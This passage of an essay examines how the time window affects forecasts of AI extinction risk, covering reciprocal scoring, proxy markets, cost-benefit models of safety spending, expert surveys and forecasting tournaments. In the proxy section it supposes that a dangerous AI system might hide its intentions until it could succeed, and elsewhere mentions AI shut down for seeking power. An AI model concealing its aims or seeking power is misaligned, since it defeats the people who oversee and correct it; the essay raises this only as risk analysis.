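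The organizer can pay everyone within weeks, while they are still alive to use the money. The method doesn't need an end date. Two groups could predict each other's probability that AI will *ever* cause extinction, and the organizer could score them the same day. A date would still help ensure that both groups had the same event in mind.

We can expect accuracy because forecasters have to coordinate with the other group without talking to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If I think the other group will study the evidence carefully, my best way to match their answer is to do the same.

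Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all write zero without doing any work, copy 100 million from a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. In each case, a forecaster who changes their answer while the others keep theirs loses the prize. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, only the third outcome is stable.

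Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcome, or no accuracy score. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The forecasters converged on a ranking that the researchers thought held up well in hindsight.

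Nobody can make that comparison for extinction. A forecaster who privately thinks the risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1% earns more by reporting 1%. If the true risk is 20% and both groups report 1%, both can earn full marks and still be wrong. The method is especially risky when a minority disagrees strongly with the majority, as on Metaculus, because scoring against the median gives everyone a reason to ignore the minority.

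Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from using a fact the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because they are more likely to find such facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A larger team is more likely to find an obscure article, but it doesn't help with an argument that most people have read and rejected. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest in 2022, also used reciprocal scoring.

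### Proxy questions

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) combine reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on questions that resolve sooner. Some of these questions can be about *proxies*, earlier events that bear on the eventual risk. Karger and colleagues warn that good proxies for long-run outcomes are "elusive", and argue that better forecasts would be enormously valuable even if they helped with planning only one to five years ahead.

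Harford thinks we might learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones, which we can observe. AIRO includes questions about such smaller disasters, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If the sizes of disasters follow a regular pattern, we can use small ones to estimate the frequency of large ones. Suppose that each time the death toll grows tenfold, disasters become a third as common. A disaster that kills eight billion people would then be 3^6, or 729, times rarer than one that kills at least 8,000.

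AI disasters may not follow any such pattern. An AI system capable of killing everyone might hide its intentions until it could succeed, so there might be no medium-sized disasters first. Years without medium-sized disasters would then be weak evidence of safety.

AIRO also uses AI capability as a proxy. Its models forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI systems are, six months ahead. Their median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a high score, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Anyone can check the score in March 2027, but that won't test the factor of 1.42, because the outcome of a proxy doesn't show whether beliefs about how it relates to catastrophe are correct.

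Forecasts of that relation can at least be checked for contradictions. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* estimates the probability that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100, given various earlier events. In May 2026 the estimate, based on two traders, was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall probability can't be above 13%. It was 45% if someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if nobody does, so the overall probability can't be below 13%. It must therefore be exactly 13%, which is possible only if revenue is certain to double and no such shutdown can happen.

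Proxy markets can also have the same problem as extinction contracts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people by 2050, and in 30% of those cases it kills everyone before the market pays. There is then a 7% chance that "Yes" pays a living owner and a 97% chance that people survive. Ignoring interest, the price should settle near 7/97 of a dollar, or 7.2 cents, even if every trader believes the probability is 10%. The bias disappears if the contract pays out before extinction could follow.

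## Which decisions depend on the window?

Prediction markets can't price extinction reliably, but governments and AI companies still make decisions that affect its probability. A good decision depends on how much an action would change the risk, when it would do so and how much it would cost. Even a 50% chance of catastrophe would be no reason to spend money on prevention if nothing could lower it, while a cheap measure that halved a 1% chance could easily be justified.

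### Turning a risk into a yearly budget

US government agencies judge safety measures by the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person.

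The window turns this sum into a yearly budget. If the 1% covers the next ten years, $100,000 comes to $10,000 a year. If it covers the next hundred years, it comes to $1,000 a year. Suppose a safety program would remove the whole risk, but only while people kept paying $3,000 each a year. The program would be a bargain in the first case and a waste of money in the second. (Dividing the sum evenly assumes that the risk is the same every year.)

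### What should governments pay?

The economist Charles Jones developed this reasoning into a model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In the model, AI can cause extinction only once, at the end of a period of five, ten or 20 years. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount could remove more than half. The model gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away, 15.8% if it is ten and 10.2% if it is 20, because a longer period allows the spending to be spread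 over more years.

These would be bad purchases by the paper's valuation. Spending 15.8% of a per-person GDP of $85,000 every year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of time units in the March 2025 version, where the model counts the protection from all ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

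The table shows spending, as a share of GDP per year, if people pay for every year and Jones's other assumptions stay the same.

| Years until the danger | Jones's result, 1% risk | Recalculated, 1% risk | Recalculated, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0 | 16.9% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 0 | 1.5% |

The 16.9% appears twice because charging for one year in five has the same effect as making the risk five times as large. With ten years to go, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. That threshold is still lower than many estimates of the risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

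The recalculated budgets depend more on the window than Jones's do. For the same 5% risk, the best yearly budget is about eleven times as large when the danger is five years away as when it is 20 years away. This is partly because people who are now 40 will have less life left to lose in 20 years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, and spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of them. Those simulations used the same model, so that share is probably too high as well.

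In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley convert a risk over a century into a risk per decade. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) to get 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same every decade. They acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, although people may also be better prepared by then.

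Their main calculation doesn't use the 1.85%. It uses the *change* in risk from a package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. This saves 181,500 American lives on average.
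2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit comes at the end of the decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the test, but it wouldn't if the benefit came much later. At the same discount rate, the $1.27 trillion is worth $400 billion if it arrives after 17 years and $328 billion if it arrives after 20. At a 3% discount rate, the package would still break even after 39 years. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. With figures they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

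Only about $10 billion of the package would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to preventing pandemics. We can therefore infer little from the result about how much to spend on AI alone.

### How long should people run a dangerous technology?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) lets the decision-maker choose the window. Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use, and asks how many years people should run it before switching it off for good.

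They should continue as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives they expect to lose:

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth.

Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an American consumes in a year, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000. At a risk of 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should run the AI. At 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so they should never switch it on.

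As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should therefore stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, they should run the AI for 40 years, which raises their consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

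The 33% p(doom) results from the decision, so people can't use it to make the decision. Each year, they need to know the risk of running the AI for one more year.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a window that starts when AI takes over the most important decisions from humans. They ask how much risk an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in return for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%.

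In the main example, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year and would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. That minimum rises to 613 years with a discount rate of 1% and falls to 118 years with a rate of 5%. If the only danger is at the moment of takeover, the planner would accept a risk of no more than 0.28%.

These limits are strict because the model places a very high value on life. It measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth over 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept certain extinction after about 63 years, or a risk of about 16% at the moment of takeover.

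The table shows the share of all consumption that Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up, every year forever, to remove each danger. They calculate these shares using logarithmic utility, which in their model makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption.

| Danger | Discount rate of 3% | Discount rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction 100 years after takeover | 92% | 27% |
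| 10% risk of extinction at takeover | 87% | 81% |

Two planners who agree completely about the danger but use different discount rates could pay very different amounts to prevent a catastrophe a century away, though they would pay about the same to prevent an immediate one.

### The extinction rate in the Stern Review

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government, assumes a constant 0.1% chance of human extinction each year and discounts future people's welfare at that rate because they might never exist. The review's lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, thought it was wrong to discount their welfare just because they will live later.

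This rate amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction from any cause over a century, and leaves humanity less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

Suppose an economist wants to add a 10% risk of extinction from AI to Stern's rate. At Stern's rate alone, a benefit 100 years away counts for 90% of its full value. If the 10% risk covers the whole century, the benefit counts for 81%. If the risk is 10% in every decade, the benefit counts for only 32%, and projects such as sea walls and new forests look much less worthwhile. If the 10% risk comes from a single dangerous transition in the next decade, with no risk from AI afterwards, the benefit counts for 81% again. The economist needs to know the window and whether the risk continues after it.

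Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a continuing risk weakens people's incentive to prevent extinction. A selfish person discounts the future because they might die and because everyone might die. A family that cares equally about all its generations can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction. Both become more impatient when they learn that extinction is more likely, so they are less willing to make sacrifices now for safety later.

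This holds for a danger that continues at a constant rate. When people can remove a one-time danger, a higher risk gives them more reason to do so. At $10 million a life, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million a person, ten times as much as removing a 1% risk.

### When a single window misleads

Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence within 20 years, and it is certain to come eventually. Whenever it comes, there is a 20% chance of disaster. The risk is then 16% over 20 years (80% × 20%) and 20% over all time.

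A government is considering two policies. One would slow AI development and cut the chance of superintelligence within 20 years to 50%. The other would fund safety research that takes 20 years to produce results and then halves the danger of any later transition.

| Policy | Risk within 20 years | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16% | 20% |
| Delay | 10% | 20% |
| Slow research | 16% | 18% |

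Over 20 years, delay seems to reduce the risk by more than a third, and research seems useless. Over all time, only research lowers the risk. A government that considered only one of these windows would see no benefit from one of the policies.

Delaying superintelligence can be valuable even if the total risk stays the same, because people get to live through the years of delay. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, which gives them an average of 100 more years to live, and superintelligence wouldn't change that rate. If someone builds it today, with a 20% chance of killing everyone, people can expect to live 80 more years on average. If the builder waits ten years and the risk is still 20%, people can expect about 82.

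The answer changes if superintelligence would also cure diseases. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate to 0.5%, so that people live another 200 years on average. With a 20% chance of disaster, people can expect 160 more years if they build it today and about 154 if they wait ten years, because some of them would die before the cures arrived. Waiting is worthwhile only if ten years of work lower the chance of disaster below about 17%. This calculation counts only people alive now and gives distant years of life the same weight as the next few.

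Delay also lowers the total risk if it leads people to abandon the project. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety research can no longer lower the risk, and only then decide whether to go ahead. An EA Forum post also called *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error that had affected the results. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

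### Decisions that don't need a calendar date

A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know how much the release would add to the risk of catastrophe, not the chance of catastrophe by 2050.

Jones has a second model for this kind of choice, in which the AI again raises growth to 10% a year but all the danger comes at the moment people adopt it. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth accepting.

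| Risk-aversion coefficient | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

All else being equal, these limits would be the same in 2027 and 2047, so they are an exception to the rule that a probability of catastrophe needs a date.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because the model only compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it, and a company can usually also wait. To compare releasing a system now with releasing it in two years, the company has to know how much safer the system could become in that time. It should also consider its rivals, because holding back may hardly change the total risk if another company is about to release an equally dangerous system.

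Longtermists, who give great weight to people who could live in the distant future, have a different reason to ignore dates. If humanity could last for millions of years, whether a catastrophe ever happens matters far more than whether it happens in 2040 or 2090. They would see little value in a policy that only delays superintelligence.

David Thorstad replies that if the risk is high and stays high, reducing it now is worth much less than longtermists think. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. People who survive this century can then expect human history to last about five centuries, counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds 1% of five centuries, or five years, to the expected length of human history. If the risk is 1% in every century, they can expect 100 centuries, and the same reduction adds a hundred years. Even removing this century's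 risk adds just one century in either case, because the risk returns in the next.

A longtermist can answer that the danger won't last. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in every later one, humanity can expect to last another million years if it survives this century, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds an expected 10,000 years. The disagreement is therefore about how far the risk will fall after the dangerous period. Longtermists need an estimate of how the risk changes over time, even if they may not need the date of a catastrophe.

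Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policies on the value of the distant future, because doing so could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would reject that. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which the date of a catastrophe matters because people live for a limited time. They calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people who were alive in 2025. For a catastrophe in 2135, the share would be close to zero.

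### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these figures even when they specify a timeframe. A government that restricts what people can do has to justify it to them, and they see only three ways to justify a probability:

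- **Past cases.** Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI.
- **A theory.** Physics and records of small impacts let scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids. No comparable theory describes technological progress and how governments will respond to it.
- **Personal judgment.** Forecasters can ask others to trust their judgment because of their record on other questions, but a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can predict extinction.

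Another problem with the third way is that a forecaster could give 1% to a one-in-a-million risk and still have an excellent record. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show from their logarithmic scores that the other forecaster is better.

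Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with outstanding records. Both groups answered the same question with the same deadline and had months to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect many of the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

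One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, they would increase the risk. The reader agreed that good policies should help if the risk is low, but thought they should also help if it is high.

A government can sometimes make a decision without a precise p(doom). The benefits of Shulman and Thornley's package equal its costs if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so the government only has to decide whether the true reduction is larger than that. This is easier than estimating p(doom), but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that nobody has data on the reduction either. With the threshold, people can at least see what they have to believe to support or oppose the package.

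Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single p(doom). If people were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, but it's hard to say what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their systems do what users want. A forecaster can still compare two specific policies, such as requiring outside safety tests or not requiring them, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI policy.

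Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check within a few years. To be useful, these forecasts need both a date and an event that matters for policy. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as doing well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate and thought it meant little for policy.

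## Do people's estimates change when the window changes?

The probability that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe is at least as high as the probability that it causes one within the next 100 years. Someone answering a survey may not notice this. If people give roughly the same number whatever the deadline, we can learn little about their beliefs from the deadline in the question.

A researcher can test whether estimates change with the window by randomly dividing people into groups and asking each group about a different window. The groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording. Asking one person about several windows is a weaker test, because people who see the dates side by side can adjust their answers to make them consistent.

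### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The closest thing to such an experiment on AI is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey gave each researcher one of three questions at random. The basic version asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second version added "within the next 100 years". The third, like the first, had no time limit, but it named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

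The sample sizes and means below come from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no window | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances, next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI, no window | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Answers were slightly lower with the 100-year limit, as they should be. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by 1.8 percentage points. Researchers' answers varied so much that chance alone could explain the difference in means (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 3.9 points). The six-point fall in the share who gave at least 10% is harder to dismiss, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

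The answers to the version about control are a reason not to read much into small differences. Failing to control AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability should be no higher than the probability in the basic version, but its mean was 3.2 points higher. Naming a specific danger therefore raised the answers by more than the 100-year limit lowered them. In the 2022 survey, the median was also higher for the control version, at 10% compared with 5% for the basic version.

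All the researchers also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received 9% on average. This was the lowest mean of all the questions, though it should have been the highest, because the question had no deadline, assumed the technology would exist and covered at least as many bad outcomes as the others. Perhaps people give less to the extremes when they must divide 100% among five outcomes.

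Estimates also depend far more on who answers than they did on the 100-year limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a slightly adapted version of the basic question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%.

### Is a small difference a mistake?

People's estimates don't necessarily change much when the window changes. If the danger comes from one transition that is very likely to happen within a century, the probability of catastrophe within 100 years should be almost as high as the probability for all time.

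The researchers' own timelines support two different answers about how much of the risk falls within 100 years. Together they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, then 24 years away. If the danger comes with that technology, most of it falls within 100 years. But they gave a 50% chance of the full automation of labor only by 2116, then 93 years away. If the danger comes with full automation, and full automation is sure to come eventually, only about half of the risk falls within 100 years, and the mean for that window should have been eight or nine percent, not 14.4%. The two definitions describe nearly the same achievement, and Grace and colleagues can't explain why the forecasts are about 70 years apart.

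The results therefore fit equally well whether researchers read the question carefully and expected the danger this century, skipped over the words "within the next 100 years", or pictured roughly the next century even when the question had no deadline. The survey didn't include a ten-year version, which would have helped to separate these explanations because few people in 2023 thought that nearly all the risk would come within ten years.

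The researchers were not applying a constant yearly risk to the whole future. A constant rate that adds up to 14.4% over a century adds up to 100% over all time, but their average answer with no window was 16.2%.

In the same survey, AI researchers did distinguish between windows when the contrast was obvious. Some of them estimated the chance of an explosive acceleration in technology after high-level machine intelligence, and the median was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60%. Nearly the same number of people answered for each window, so the same people were probably comparing the two.

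Even then, the form of the question affects the estimates. On the timeline questions, half of the researchers were given a year and asked how likely AI was to reach a milestone by then. The other half were given a probability and asked for the year. The date by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving was 34 years away with the first form and 17 years away with the second.

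### AI Impacts' argument about the floor

The research group AI Impacts randomly assigned its survey respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question, so each group is a fair sample of all the respondents. About a quarter answered the 100-year version, and the other three quarters answered one of the other two. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explained this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, after some critics concluded from the 100-year figure that hardly anyone had answered questions about extinction.

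Grace then combines the versions. A 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time, and a 5% chance from one cause implies at least a 5% chance from all causes. So the median researcher's probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens is at least 5%.

This argument holds even if people ignored the window. If the researchers who saw "within the next 100 years" answered for all time instead, their 5% is already an estimate for all time. If they were thinking only of their own lifetimes, their estimate for all time should still be at least 5%.

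Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% over all time can put it at no more than 5% within 100 years, and could believe that the next century is almost safe. Neither the all-time figure nor the 100-year figure sets a minimum for the next ten years. A journalist who wants to report that AI researchers see a 5% risk this century has to rely on the 655 people who answered the 100-year version, and assume that they read it carefully.

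Grace also admits that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much for disempowerment, and that there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low. Another objection comes from an experiment in which people read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace doubts that this explains the survey results, because someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

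### Three months or six?

Research on ordinary political forecasts makes it more plausible that people overlook the window. Philip Tetlock describes the clearest test in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested that forecasters would neglect the length of a window, just as people in earlier studies had given the same answers whether 2,000 or 200,000 migratory birds were at stake. He expected forecasters to replace the hard question of how likely an event is within a given period with the easier question of how strong the arguments are that it will happen.

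Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked with Tetlock, tested this with forecasts about the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. She randomly assigned people to estimate the chance that it would fall within either three months or six. She tested both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The last column shows what the three-month estimate would become over six months at a constant hazard rate.

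| Forecasters | Three months | Six months | Six months at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that if the regime survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. They very probably didn't believe this. The superforecasters gave it a 15% chance of falling in the first three months, and their answers imply about an 11% chance for the next three if it survived, which is reasonable. Mellers ran several such studies, and in a 2015 talk published by Edge, Tetlock gave the two periods as six and twelve months rather than three and six.

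Researchers who answer surveys about AI may behave more like the ordinary forecasters. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI and may lack general forecasting skills. But people could easily miss a change as small as three months to six, and they may find it harder to overlook the difference between one decade and five. When the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed the American public in 2023, 66% of respondents said extinction caused by AI was "not at all likely" in the next ten years, and 46% said so for the next 50 years.

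### One trip or a lifetime of driving

A window can also affect whether people take a risk seriously. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, tried to explain why so few drivers wore seat belts. Earlier research had found that people rarely protect themselves voluntarily against very unlikely threats. A driver who thinks about one trip at a time sees only a very unlikely threat each time, and so never sees a reason to buckle up. Slovic and colleagues suggested that more drivers might wear seat belts if they thought about the risk over a lifetime of driving.

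A 1985 article, *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, gives the numbers. The chance of dying on any one car trip in the United States was about one in four million. But people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, about one person in 140 dies in a car accident, and one in three has an injury that disables them for at least a day. (The figures are rough, since 50,000 trips at one in four million each would give about one in 80.)

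The same thing could happen with AI. A catastrophe with a constant chance of 0.1% a year may seem too unlikely to worry about, but the same risk adds up to about 7% over 75 years. Someone can therefore choose a long window to alarm people or a short one to reassure them.

The 1978 paper argued that a lifetime view *may* change behavior, but did not show that it does. Slovic later worked with Norman Schwalm on advertisements that emphasized the lifetime risk. Several hundred volunteers watched them and filled in questionnaires, but people's opinions of an advertisement don't show whether they will wear a seat belt.

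### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance, by each of three dates, that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers of 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts.

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
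|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

These answers depend on the window. The superforecasters' probability for 2100 is 3,800 times their probability for 2030, and the experts' is 150 times theirs. At a constant hazard rate, the probability for 2100 would be only about ten times the probability for 2030. Converting the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 into a 2030 figure at a constant rate would give about 0.04%, which is 400 times their actual estimate.

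The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the nearest date. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' estimate, but for extinction by 2100 it was only eight times as high. For a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the ratio falls from 35 for 2030 to about six for 2100. The experts also disagreed with each other most about 2030, with answers spread over roughly ten orders of magnitude.

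In percentage points, however, the gap between the groups grows with the window, from 0.02 points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100. The disagreement about 2100 is therefore the important one for calculating expected deaths. The ratio for 2030 compares two tiny probabilities, one in a million and one in 5,000, which few people can reliably tell apart.

The two groups also differ on how the yearly risk changes over time. The experts' figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.05% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.04% from 2051 to 2100, so they expected the danger to peak before the middle of the century or soon after. The superforecasters' figures imply a yearly risk that rises from about 0.0015% in the first period to 0.007% in the second.

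After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction from any cause if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. Extending the window by a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. The experts seem to have expected any catastrophe to follow AGI fairly quickly.

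### How have the early forecasts done?

Nobody can check the tournament's figures for 2100, but 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

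The experts' better results on AI don't show that they are right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which covered subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. People with more accurate short-term forecasts didn't give consistently higher or lower probabilities of disaster by 2100.

The errors do affect some windows more than others, though, and the tournament's figures for the nearer dates are probably the most outdated. Someone who expected AI to advance slowly would have put too little of the risk before 2030 and 2050. If that person now expects advanced AI 20 years sooner but still thinks it equally dangerous, their probability for 2050 could rise several times over, while their probability for 2100 rises only a little.

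### A disagreement about when

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and trying to find the sources of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median answers at the end of the eight weeks.

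| Question | Skeptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptics thought AI had nearly a one in three chance of doing severe harm eventually, and many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high. A reader who saw only their figures for 2100 would conclude that they thought AI was almost harmless. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at about 90%, but they disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than humans at everything, and about what would happen then.

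We can't attribute the groups' closer estimates to the longer window alone, because the outcome changed too. The question about 1,000 years also counted a major fall in population and very low well-being among the people who remained. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their figure for existential catastrophe. The wider outcome could explain that difference, or the skeptics could expect the yearly risk to be much higher after 2100. To find out which, the institute would have had to ask about the same outcome over both windows.

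The debate barely narrowed the disagreement. The skeptics started with a 0.10% probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, and the worried experts started with 25%. Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their estimates for 2100. The institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

### What 241 language models say

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the survey's basic question, which has no time window, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, and longer reasoning hardly changed the answers.

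This agreement can't show whether the window affects the estimates, because every model received the same question. A model's 10% could be for this century or for all time, or it could be a number that often appeared next to the words "existential risk" in its training data. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. If the models are averaging published estimates, some of those estimates are for 2070, some are for 2100 and some have no date, so the average doesn't apply to any particular window.

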